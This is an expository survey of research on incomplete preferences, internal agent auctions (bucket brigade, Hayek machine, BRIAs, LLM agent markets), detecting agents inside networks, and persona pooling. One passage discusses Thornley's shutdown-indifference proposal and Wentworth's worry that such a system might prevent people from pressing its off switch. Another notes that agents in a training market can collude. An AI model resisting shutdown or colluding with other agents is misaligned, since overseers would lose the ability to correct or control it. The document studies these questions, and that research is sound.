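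How much each member gains depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose each member gives their three toppings utilities of 2, 1 and 0. They start half of all evenings with mushrooms and the other half with anchovies. When they have anchovies, someone always offers them pepperoni in exchange, but when they have mushrooms, someone offers them anchovies only one time in four. If both members give up their vetoes, they lose anchovies far more often than they gain them, and David is worse off. David would refuse this contract but could accept a randomised one, in which John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability ¼.

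| | Mushrooms | Anchovies | Pepperoni | Average utility for John | Average utility for David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 1.375 | 0.75 |
| Randomised contract | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The probability of ¼ keeps anchovies as frequent as before. The only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushrooms on one evening in eight, which both members welcome. Wentworth and Lorell apply this method to any player that prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. They argue that such preferences are unstable because a contract can improve on them. Gaps in other preferences are harmless, because the options on either side can have the same utility.

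After signing the randomised contract, the committee behaves like a single player whose utility is John's plus twice David's. This utility is 1 for mushrooms and 4 each for anchovies and pepperoni. Keeping both vetoes yields 2.5 per evening, while the contract yields 2.875, the most that any arrangement can achieve.

The argument works only if the members can make binding agreements and expect the same swaps. If John thought that pepperoni offers were rare and David thought they were common, there might be no probability that suited both. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that their model is inconsistent, because the members look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they decide on a swap. They suggest that the foresight might come from elsewhere, such as a designer, evolution or a training process that shapes the preferences in advance.

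### The single-sweetening case

Thornley's objection centres on that inconsistency. Suppose John and David have mushrooms and know that they can swap them for anchovies, and then the anchovies for pepperoni. This is a *single-sweetening* case, because the last option is an improved version of the first and the middle option is not comparable to either. If John judges the first swap by itself, he vetoes it, and they keep the mushrooms although both would prefer the pepperoni.

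Thornley agrees that this is a mistake but blames the short-sighted use of the veto, not the incomplete preferences. A player can instead compare whole plans and reject any plan if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. This rules out keeping the mushrooms, because accepting both swaps is better for both John and David. The player may still either stop at anchovies or go on to pepperoni.

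| Rule | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Members veto single swaps | Mushrooms |
| Members give up both vetoes | Pepperoni |
| Player rejects inferior plans | Anchovies or pepperoni |

Comparing plans also prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose the player starts with pepperoni and can swap it for anchovies, and then the anchovies for mushrooms. A player that chooses freely wherever it has a gap might accept both swaps and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the player has already turned down. Under this policy, a player that had given up pepperoni would keep the anchovies. If the player's strict preferences are transitive and it can predict its own later choices, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

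All this assumes the player knows which swaps will come. Wentworth replied that a player can look ahead without knowing this, but such a player can still compare plans that involve chance. Suppose the pepperoni offer comes with probability q after the first swap. With the utilities above, accepting every swap is worth 2q to John and 2 − q to David, compared with 1 and 0 for keeping the mushrooms. If q is above ½, both prefer to accept, so they need no contract. If q is below ½, John has a good reason to refuse, so keeping the mushrooms isn't a mistake.

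One critic objected that the player should accept even then, since it can never get anything it likes less than mushrooms and may get something better. This objection treats a gap in the player's preferences as indifference. The player has no preference between anchovies and mushrooms, but John does, and at q = 0.4 the gamble is worth only 0.8 to him. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a weaker principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, which requires a player to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. It does not apply here, because the gamble often leads to anchovies, which the player does not prefer to mushrooms.

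Thornley also doubts that a short-sighted player would complete its preferences. If the player can see the pepperoni offer coming, it can plan for it, and if it can't, it doesn't know that it missed anything and has no reason to change its preferences. The contract argument therefore applies best when someone with foresight sets the preferences of a player that will later trade without foresight.

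### Petersen's proof and the remaining dispute

Petersen turned the idea of comparing plans into a general rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. It builds on a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The player first removes every plan that is worse than another, then every plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at any earlier point. The rule never requires the player to act against a preference.

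Petersen proved that a player who follows this rule never chooses a plan when a strictly better one is available, provided the player's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. When there are chance events whose probabilities do not depend on what the player intends to do afterwards, picking the best plan at each point is enough. If the probabilities do depend on this, the player also has to predict its later choices and reason backwards from them. In the single-sweetening case, the rule allows the player to end with anchovies or pepperoni, as Thornley's rule does. A player who does not know about the second swap may keep the mushrooms and regret it, but Petersen points out that the same could happen to a player with complete preferences who was indifferent between mushrooms and anchovies.

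Wentworth and Lorell show that a committee that vetoes one swap at a time can miss gains that all its members want, and that it can get them by completing its preferences. Petersen proves that this isn't the only way. The two results are compatible because they concern players with different amounts of foresight. Neither shows which kind of player evolution or training would produce, and Thornley concedes that a player with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to preserve those gaps.

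The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a gap in preferences. In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that once the player has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so the rule merely completes them at the start. Petersen compares the player to a mule that cannot decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but a preference for hay would not explain why it could just as well have gone to the water, and may do so next time.

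The difference matters to both of them because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI system that does not resist being shut down. The system should have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses its off switch and outcomes in which nobody does. Wentworth worries that it might pick a plan in which nobody presses the switch and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen replies that the gap is needed for a different purpose, to make the system unwilling to give up anything to change the probability that someone presses the switch, and that further conditions in Thornley's proposal govern what the system does.

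New options can narrow a player's freedom of choice over time. Suppose a player gives up pepperoni for anchovies, and someone then unexpectedly offers mushrooms. The player has no preference between mushrooms and anchovies, but it can't accept mushrooms because it has already turned down pepperoni. Petersen proved a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable only when they are in the same group, the player always remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups. Mushrooms, pepperoni and anchovies meet this condition, with anchovies in a group of their own. Petersen's result does not cover the committee in Wentworth's original example, which started the debate, because one of its four pizzas has both toppings and is comparable to pepperoni and to mushrooms, which are not comparable to each other.

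## Internal agents that bid for control

A subagent committee changes course only when all its members agree, but internal agents can also compete for control. Each agent bids for the right to take the next step, and the highest bidder wins. No designer assigns the work or calculates what an intermediate step is worth, so the system relies on payments between agents to identify useful steps.

### Paying the previous agent

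Suppose a help line earns 10 for each correct answer, and a caller reports a fault. A routing agent wins the call with a bid of 5 and sends it to the repair desk. There a repair agent bids 8 for the right to answer, pays it to the routing agent, answers correctly and collects the 10. The routing agent gains 3 and the repair agent gains 2. If the call had gone to the billing desk, where no agent knew the answer, the next bid might have been 1, and the routing agent would have lost 4.

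The routing agent receives nothing from the company and profits only if it puts the next agent in a good position. An effective utility gives a selector the same kind of signal, but a modeller has to compute it from the policies of all later agents. Here the next bid replaces that calculation.

The computer scientist John Holland developed this method of payment, the *bucket brigade*, for programs made up of many simple rules. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) explains that each rule has a number called its *strength* and posts a message when it finds certain other messages. A rule bids a fraction of its strength, and the fraction is larger if the rule's conditions are more specific. If it wins, it pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. A rule that bids an eighth of its strength and earns 10 each time it acts will settle at a strength of 80, where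 its payments equal its income.

The rules need no record of long sequences, but reward travels back only one step per repetition, so it takes about ten repetitions to reach a rule that acts ten steps before the reward. Holland suggested speeding this up with general rules that stay active throughout a task such as going home. Such a rule is still active when the reward arrives, so the next time the task begins, it can pass credit to the rule that started the task. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (1987) warned that the bucket brigade might still not reinforce long sequences enough, and proposed a hierarchy that keeps every chain short.

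### When ownership is unclear

Several of Holland's rules could act at once, and all rules active when a reward arrived shared it equally. Suppose three rules share a reward of 12, so each gets 4. A fourth rule that becomes active at the same moment also gets a share, even if its action reduces the reward to 8. It then receives 2 each time and profits as long as it bids less than that. Holland showed that a parasitic rule loses money if the rule it lives off often fails to act afterwards, but he did not consider the case in which the parasite and a useful rule are active together.

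The *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, avoids shared rewards by selling the whole world to one agent at a time. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) introduced the first version. The winner of each auction pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward as well as the next winner's bid. Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) gives three conditions for the market: everything is owned by some agent, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these conditions, if the agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside. Agents that accept bad trades go broke, and the program removes them.

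Breaking these conditions made the system perform much worse. An owner can normally refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, and it loses no money because it pays itself. When Baum and Durdanovic instead drew the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, owners could no longer be sure of keeping ownership, and the system never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. When new agents received money from outside the market, the population learned to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. A high tax also hurt performance because it took money that useful agents needed to survive.

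With the conditions in place, the machine learned to copy a tower of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, with a reward only at the end. The agents started as random programs. In the best run, they solved almost 90% of puzzles with towers of 200 blocks, and hundreds of agents acted in turn on each puzzle. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved towers of at most eight blocks. Both results depended on a ready-made function that counts correctly placed blocks. Without it, the machine still solved towers of about 50 blocks. On Rubik's cube, it stopped improving about halfway to a solution, because the next useful program was too long to find by random changes.

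The case for several agents again rests on separate limits, as it did for specialists with their own information bounds. Here, the limit is wealth, since no agent can spend another's. But there can be far fewer roles than agents. The population in the block puzzles had more than 1,000 agents, and Baum and Durdanovic recognised only three types: those that cleared away wrong blocks, those that stacked blocks, and those that declared the puzzle finished.

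### A standard for bounded learners

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) first define what a bounded decision maker should achieve, then prove that an auction achieves it.

Standard decision theory assumes *logical omniscience*, the ability to work out every relevant mathematical fact. Suppose one option pays 0.6 and another pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The standard theory recommends calculating the digit and then choosing. A decision maker that cannot calculate the digit in time, and can predict such digits no better than coin tosses, should take the 0.6.

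In the new theory, the player faces an endless series of choices. In round t it picks an option, estimates its reward as e_t and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given. A *hypothesis* is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward h_t in each round. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, must meet two requirements for a given set of hypotheses.

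*No overestimation* means that, in the long run, the player must get on average at least as much as it expects. Formally, for any positive number, the average of e_t − r_t over the first T rounds eventually stays below that number as T grows.

*Coverage* concerns hypotheses that promise more than the player's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The player must test each of them by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M, and the hypothesis must do badly. Its record up to round T,

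Σ_{t∈M, t≤T} (r_t − h_t)

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the player rejects it.

A player can meet either requirement alone without choosing well. If it always estimates 0, it never overestimates, and if it always estimates 1, it never has to test anything. Together, the requirements rule out both strategies. If a hypothesis always delivers the 0.6 it promises, its record never falls, so the player can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. Because the player also must not overestimate, its average reward has to reach 0.6 in the long run.

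### Five rounds of the auction

In the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The player follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. All hypotheses also receive an *allowance*. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, but the average allowance paid out per round must shrink to zero.

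In the following example, the player chooses in each round between a fixed payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, and a new remote digit of π. There are three hypotheses:

- **Payment** recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount.
- **Digit-0.45** recommends the digit and promises 0.45.
- **Digit-0.9** recommends the digit and promises 0.9.

Each starts with nothing and receives 0.6/t at the start of round t, which is 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.12.

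| Round | Fixed payment | Payment bids | Digit-0.45 bids | Digit-0.9 bids | Reward | Winner's wealth before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0 | 0.60 → 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | **0.70** | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.50** | 1 | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.45 | **0.90** | 0 | 1.15 → 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.37 | 1 | 1.37 → 1.92 |

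Digit-0.9 can bid only 0.60 in the first round and loses all of it. A lucky digit in round 3 gives it enough to bid the full 0.9 it promises in round 4. The player therefore gives up a certain 0.7 in that round and gets nothing. By round 5, Digit-0.9 has too little left to outbid Digit-0.45. Its record over its three tests is (0 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.9) + (0 − 0.9) = −1.7.

Wealth prevents a hypothesis from repeatedly winning with promises it does not keep. The allowance gives a hypothesis another chance after bad luck. Without it, Digit-0.45 could lose its last wealth on a single 0 and never bid again, even though it delivers slightly more than it promises on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the player's estimate, it must lack the wealth to bid what it promises. Since its total allowance has no upper limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests, which is what coverage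 requires.

The allowance also has to shrink, because it funds overestimates. The player's estimates in the table add up to 3.15 and its rewards to 2.70, an overestimate of 0.45. No hypothesis can have negative wealth, so the total overestimate can never exceed the total allowance. After 1,000 rounds the total allowance is about 13.5, so the average overestimate is less than 0.014 per round.

### What the standard guarantees

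If the same choices continue, Payment keeps the player's estimate at 0.7 or higher in every second round, with finitely many exceptions. In the other rounds, adding hypotheses that promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on for the digit raises the estimate to at least ½ in the limit. The average reward must then reach 0.6. A player that cannot predict the digits can do this only by taking the payment when it is 0.7 and the digit when the payment is 0.3, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

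Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If the player can efficiently identify options that are sure to give at least certain computable rewards, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. The same holds with mean rewards in place of the minimums when the options' rewards look random to a player with its computing power.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. They put no bound on the number of rounds the player needs, so it may choose badly in the first million. They are also *myopic*, because they cover only the reward in the current round and ignore effects on later ones. If each step of a call were a separate round, a routing agent whose work produced a reward only at the next step would earn nothing in this auction. The bucket brigade solves this problem, but without comparable guarantees.

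A BRIA also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the BRIA's choice, always recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1, so the BRIA would never test it.

The theory handles some choices that theories assuming logical omniscience cannot. Suppose one option gives a reward of ½, and a second gives 1 if the player's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A player that knew its own choice in advance would always want to make the other one. A BRIA learns to take the ½, because the second option gives 0 whenever the player takes it. In problems where the environment predicts the player, BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. When two BRIAs play a game, many outcomes are possible, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the theory does not determine which one they reach.

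A BRIA does not need a population of internal agents. It is defined only in terms of choices, estimates and tests. Oesterheld and colleagues, in their proof about games, construct BRIAs that test hypotheses at random times, without wealth or bids. An auction is just one way to build a BRIA, so good long-run behaviour is not evidence that it contains competing agents.

### Traders in logical induction

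The theory builds on *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a prediction market among programs called traders. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) explains that, roughly, a share in a statement pays off when someone proves it, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The main result is that no trader running in polynomial time can dominate the market. For example, if a trader could reliably profit from a pattern in the digits of π, the prices would have to adjust to that pattern.

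Traders bet on what is true, whereas the hypotheses of a BRIA compete over what to do. Many traders can be tested at the same time because a statement can be proved whether or not anyone acts on it, but a hypothesis about an action is tested only when the player takes that action. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the market's probabilities are unreliable for actions the player does not take, which makes it hard to use them to choose actions. Random choices would solve this, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require randomness. Logical induction also makes probabilities fit together across statements, and there is no comparable result for BRIAs yet.

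### Learning how much to bid

The agents in the Hayek machine improved through mutation and bankruptcy. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a fixed action and a neural network that learned how much to bid. Unlike earlier bucket brigades, their system came with a proof that if every agent bids the true long-term value of its action, the player behaves optimally and no agent gains by bidding differently.

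The proof uses a *Vickrey auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction, each agent then does best to bid what winning is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a chain of auctions, the winner's profit is

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. This formula creates money, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays less. An agent can therefore bid far too much at no cost to itself, which makes the steps before it look more valuable than they are. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

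They prevented this by giving every agent a clone with the same action. When both bid the true value, the two highest bids are equal and the buyer pays what the seller receives. Clones also make some bad arrangements less likely. Without them, an agent that values winning at 1 could bid 100 while a better one that values it at 2 bids 0. Neither would gain by changing its bid alone, as with the agents that both chose A. Cloning doubles the number of agents without adding new actions, so here too the number of agents depends on how the designer sets up the competition.

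The experiments were small. In a chain of six positions with a reward only at the far end, the populations without clones failed to learn the best route. The population that learned fastest had clones and paid the seller the second-highest bid, so money was always conserved. In another test, agents chose among ready-made skills to reach one of two goals. When the reward moved to the other goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills, and fewer of its network weights changed. Chang and colleagues describe this as suggestive evidence that local payments let parts of the system learn independently.

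### Markets of language-model agents

In all these systems, one agent at a time buys control of the whole situation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *wide market*, which divides the situation into separate goods so that several agents can work at once. They leave open how to price goods that are worth more together than apart and how to assign ownership when no agent can see everything.

They also show that a market can reproduce the calculations of an ordinary neural network if each layer counts as an agent. But the modeller gives money only to the agents that match the network's layers, so the construction shows that a network can be described as a market, not that its layers competed.

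*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hayek machine to language models. Its agents all use the same unchanging model but differ in their instructions, bids and wealth. Each agent has one instruction for when to compete and another for what to do if it wins. The winner pays its predecessor, as before. Bankrupt agents leave, and the model writes new ones by varying the instructions of rich agents or correcting those of failed agents.

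Each new agent receives a permanent bid just above its competitors' bids, so it wins the first auction it enters and gets at least one test. An agent that bids more than it earns eventually goes bankrupt, while one that bids too little prospers and has offspring that enter with slightly higher bids. The surviving bids therefore approach the value of acting, although no agent changes its own. Qi and colleagues also tried bids proportional to wealth, similar to Holland's, but fixed bids worked better.

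On a set of mathematics problems, agents based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, started at 15.9% and reached 57.0% in the best run and 43.9% on average. The same model scores 51.9% as a single agent with no limit on the length of its answers. On questions about company finances, the market did better than a single agent even on average.

| Version | Average score on financial questions |
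|---|---|
| Single agent with all tools | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without varying successful agents | 33.5% |
| Without correcting failed agents | 26.0% |

Most of the benefit thus seems to come from replacing agents, and less from the auctions. In the finance test, Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all the tools to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. After training, all payments stop and the bids only determine which agent has priority. The finished system is therefore one model with a ranked list of instructions produced by the earlier competition.

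Bankruptcy does not stop agents from colluding during training. If two agents overpay each other, the payments cancel out. Qi and colleagues show that such a group can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. The market then selects the group as a unit, although each member still has its own account.

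## Looking for agents inside trained neural networks

The designer of an auction between internal agents can point to each agent's account, and a modeller likewise puts the specialists on a help line or the members on a committee. Training a neural network produces millions or billions of numbers, with no labels to show which of them belong to an agent. Someone who suspects that the trained network contains several agents, or even one, needs evidence that doesn't already assume they exist.

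### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that charges the most profitable price passes this test because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that blocks a pipe fails because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

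Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse get used to this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left.

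Two further changes show what the mouse wants. When finding cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. When the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops adapting to where the cheese is. If it still adapted, something other than the consequences of its choice would have to explain why.

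Every variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it from its direct causes. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its policy, and the mechanism of its position includes the 0.75. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. Variables whose mechanisms adapt because of their consequences are decisions, and the variables they ultimately adapt to are goals. Decisions and goals linked in this way form one agent.

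Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct agents under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable follow any rule. Another is that no two agents share a goal.

### What the test needs in practice

To count as an agent, a system must have a chance to adapt. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. Similarly, most policies learned by trial and error are frozen once training ends, so they generally don't count as agents, though the training processes that produced them do.

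To test a component of a network, an experimenter would therefore have to retrain the network under each change. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four. A network with 1,000 components, and a mechanism for each, would have almost four million pairs. Faster procedures exist, but they usually need further assumptions. The examples in *Discovering Agents* are causal diagrams, not experiments on trained networks.

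Language models are a harder case, because a user can tell a frozen model in a prompt that its actions now have different consequences, and the model may then act differently. Whether the model has adapted depends on how the modeller treats the prompt. It has adapted if the prompt is a way of informing the model, but not if the prompt is one of the model's inputs, because its policy is then the rule that turns prompts into answers, and that rule has not changed. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

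### Components that share a goal

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In *actor–critic* learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's goal is to choose actions with high predicted reward, so the test finds two agents. A modeller who leaves out the critic's predictions finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They reject a third, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor a mechanical part, because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment.

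The test has trouble separating components that share a goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, which the robot cannot observe directly, and the test merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and suggest that a condition on recall might separate the two in future work.

Until then, the test would also count the employees of a help line as one agent, because they share a payoff even though they differ in their information and limits. It would probably also merge the router and experts of a mixture-of-experts model, since they are trained on the same objective. The test can detect only conflicting goals, so it misses any division of labour among parts that share a goal.

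### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network's output instead. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. If agent i gives outcome o the probability P_i(o), its welfare from that outcome is log P_i(o). A group of agents combines its distributions by *logarithmic pooling*:

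P(o) = (1/Z) Π_i P_i(o)^β_i

The weights β_i add up to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. This rule suits neural networks because the last layer of a language model gives each word a score, exponentiates the scores and rescales them. If each score is a weighted sum of contributions from several parts, the output is exactly a logarithmic pool of those parts. *Linear pooling* instead takes the weighted average of the probabilities. A selector that sends each call to one of several specialists produces a linear pool of their policies.

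An agent gains from joining a group if its average welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

Δ_i = Σ_o P(o) log P_i(o) − Σ_o P_i(o) log P_i(o) > 0

The question is whether every member can gain at once.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

Suppose there are only two outcomes, A and B. Agent 1 gives A the probability x₁, agent 2 gives it a different probability x₂, and the pool gives it x. The odds of A in the pool are a weighted geometric mean of the two agents' odds, so x lies between x₁ and x₂. With two outcomes, the change in welfare simplifies to

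Δ_i = (x − x_i) log[x_i / (1 − x_i)]

The logarithm is positive for an agent that favours A and negative for one that favours B. An agent therefore gains only if the pool makes its favourite outcome more likely than the agent's own distribution did.

Two agents with different probabilities can never both gain from pooling. If both favour the same outcome, the pool gives it a lower probability than the more confident agent does, so that agent loses. For example, if the agents give A probabilities of 60% and 90% and have equal weights, the pool gives A about 79%. The first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the agents favour different outcomes, the pool gives each agent's favourite a lower probability than that agent does, so both lose. If one agent is at exactly 50%, it neither gains nor loses, and the other agent loses.

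### Why three outcomes can be

With three outcomes, the agents can agree on a favourite and disagree about the other two. In the following example, both agents give their shared favourite 79%. Each gives 20% to its own second choice and 1% to the other agent's. The agents have equal weights, and welfare uses natural logarithms.

| | Shared outcome | Agent 1's private outcome | Agent 2's private outcome | Average welfare of each agent |
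|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 79% | 20% | 1% | −0.55 |
| Agent 2 alone | 79% | 1% | 20% | −0.55 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.53 |
| Linear pool | 79% | 10.5% | 10.5% | −0.84 |

Multiplying the agents' probabilities lowers the probability of any outcome that one agent considers very unlikely. This shifts probability from both private outcomes to the shared favourite and leaves both agents slightly better off. The linear pool leaves the probability of the shared favourite unchanged, and each agent has to accept a higher probability of the outcome it likes least.

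The reason is easier to see if we write the change in welfare with entropy H, which measures uncertainty:

Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − D(P‖P_i)

The divergence D is never negative, so all members can gain only if the pool is less uncertain than each of them. Linear pooling averages the members' distributions. When these differ, their average is more uncertain than the members are on average, so the weighted average of their gains is negative and at least one member loses, for any number of outcomes.

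Logarithmic pooling does not guarantee that every agent gains either. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. They also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while its own subagents lose.

### Decompositions are easy to find

A network's output distribution P can always be written as a logarithmic pool, provided that it gives every outcome some probability. With two equally weighted agents, P₂ can be any such distribution, and P₁ is then proportional to P²/P₂. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If P₂ gives each word a third, P₁ is about 66%, 24% and 10%. If P₂ is 20%, 30% and 50%, P₁ is about 77%, 18% and 5%. Both pairs produce the same output. Lee and colleagues prove that such a decomposition exists for any number of agents, all of them different.

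The mere existence of a decomposition is therefore no evidence of internal agents. Requiring every member to gain rules out some decompositions, but if one qualifies, so do others with slightly different members, because the gains change smoothly with the members' distributions. Lee and colleagues accept that the components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or character in a real network.

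### Predicting an outcome and wanting it

The theory also depends on treating an agent's predictions as its preferences. Lee and colleagues take this idea from active inference and justify using log P as a utility by pointing out that language models are trained to maximise the log-probability of text. But training adjusts the model to fit a fixed text, whereas the welfare calculation uses an agent's fixed distribution to determine which outcomes would suit that agent.

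For example, a weather forecaster that gives rain a probability of 80% scores well in training if it rains on 80% of the days when it makes that forecast. In the theory, its average welfare is −0.50 if it rains on 80% of those days and −0.22 if it rains on all of them. The theory therefore implies that the forecaster would gain from permanent rain, even though nothing in its training rewards it for causing rain.

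The step is more plausible for a language model that writes text, because its prediction of the next word also determines which word it writes. Even then, a probability describes what the model does, not what it is trying to achieve. If an agent's distribution were its goal, the agent would be best off when the pool matched that distribution exactly. It could then never gain by joining others, and the theorems about mutual gain would serve no purpose. The causal test is whether the agent would act differently if its words had different effects, which can't be determined from the distribution alone.

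### Eliciting a persona in order to suppress it

The theory's most practical application is to *personas*, consistent characters that a language model can adopt, such as a helpful assistant or a hostile one. Users have reported that after a model is trained to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. They call this the *Waluigi effect*, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in the video games.

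Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of fixed personas and fine-tuning as a small shift in their weights. They define a persona's profile v_i as log P_i minus its average under the pool. Personas oppose each other if their profiles are negatively correlated. Suppose the helpful persona gains weight but the model's output can change only slightly. To offset the helpful persona's added influence, either opposing personas must gain weight or other personas aligned with it must lose weight.

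For example, suppose a helpful persona's weight rises by 0.10, and the other personas are a hostile one with exactly the opposite profile and an indifferent one that gives all outcomes the same probability. If the output can change by at most a fifth as much as this rise alone would change it, the hostile persona's weight must rise by at least 0.08. Since the weights must add up to one, the indifferent persona's weight must fall by at least 0.18.

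The paper also describes a special case in which only one persona opposes the helpful one and no aligned persona loses weight. It concludes that the opposing persona must gain weight if the permitted change is small enough. As stated, this case cannot occur, because the paper counts neutral personas as aligned. If no aligned persona loses weight, the helpful persona's extra weight can come only from the opposing persona. The conclusion can hold if neutral personas are allowed to lose weight, as in the example. It also relies on keeping the output almost unchanged, whereas fine-tuning is often meant to change it.

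A second theorem compares two ways of making a set of bad outcomes less likely. One reinforces the helpful persona. The other first elicits the hostile persona and then suppresses it. Under the same small limit on divergence from the original model, the second method reduces the probability of those outcomes more, to first order.

The argument is geometric. Fine-tuning can only combine the profiles of existing personas, and these combinations may capture only part of the direction of change that would reduce bad outcomes most efficiently. Suppose bad outcomes have a probability of 10% and fine-tuning can change the log-probabilities by a root mean square of at most 0.1. If the existing profiles capture 60% of the ideal direction, the largest possible reduction is 1.8 percentage points. If eliciting the hostile persona raises this share to 80%, the largest possible reduction is 2.4 points.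 If the existing profiles capture the whole direction, eliciting another persona allows no further reduction.

The theorem doesn't show that developers should make a real model hostile before they make it safe. Real fine-tuning can change the personas themselves, not just their weights, and can move the model in directions that the personas don't provide. The first-order approximation is also of little use for large changes.

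### Dialogue in reasoning traces

*Reasoning models* write a long intermediate text, or *trace*, before they answer, and this text often reads like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this conversational quality is one reason the models succeed. They tested two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields. Each reasoning model was built on the same base model as one of the ordinary models.

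A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the reasoning models were to display each behaviour at least twice in a trace, after adjusting for the problem and the trace's length.

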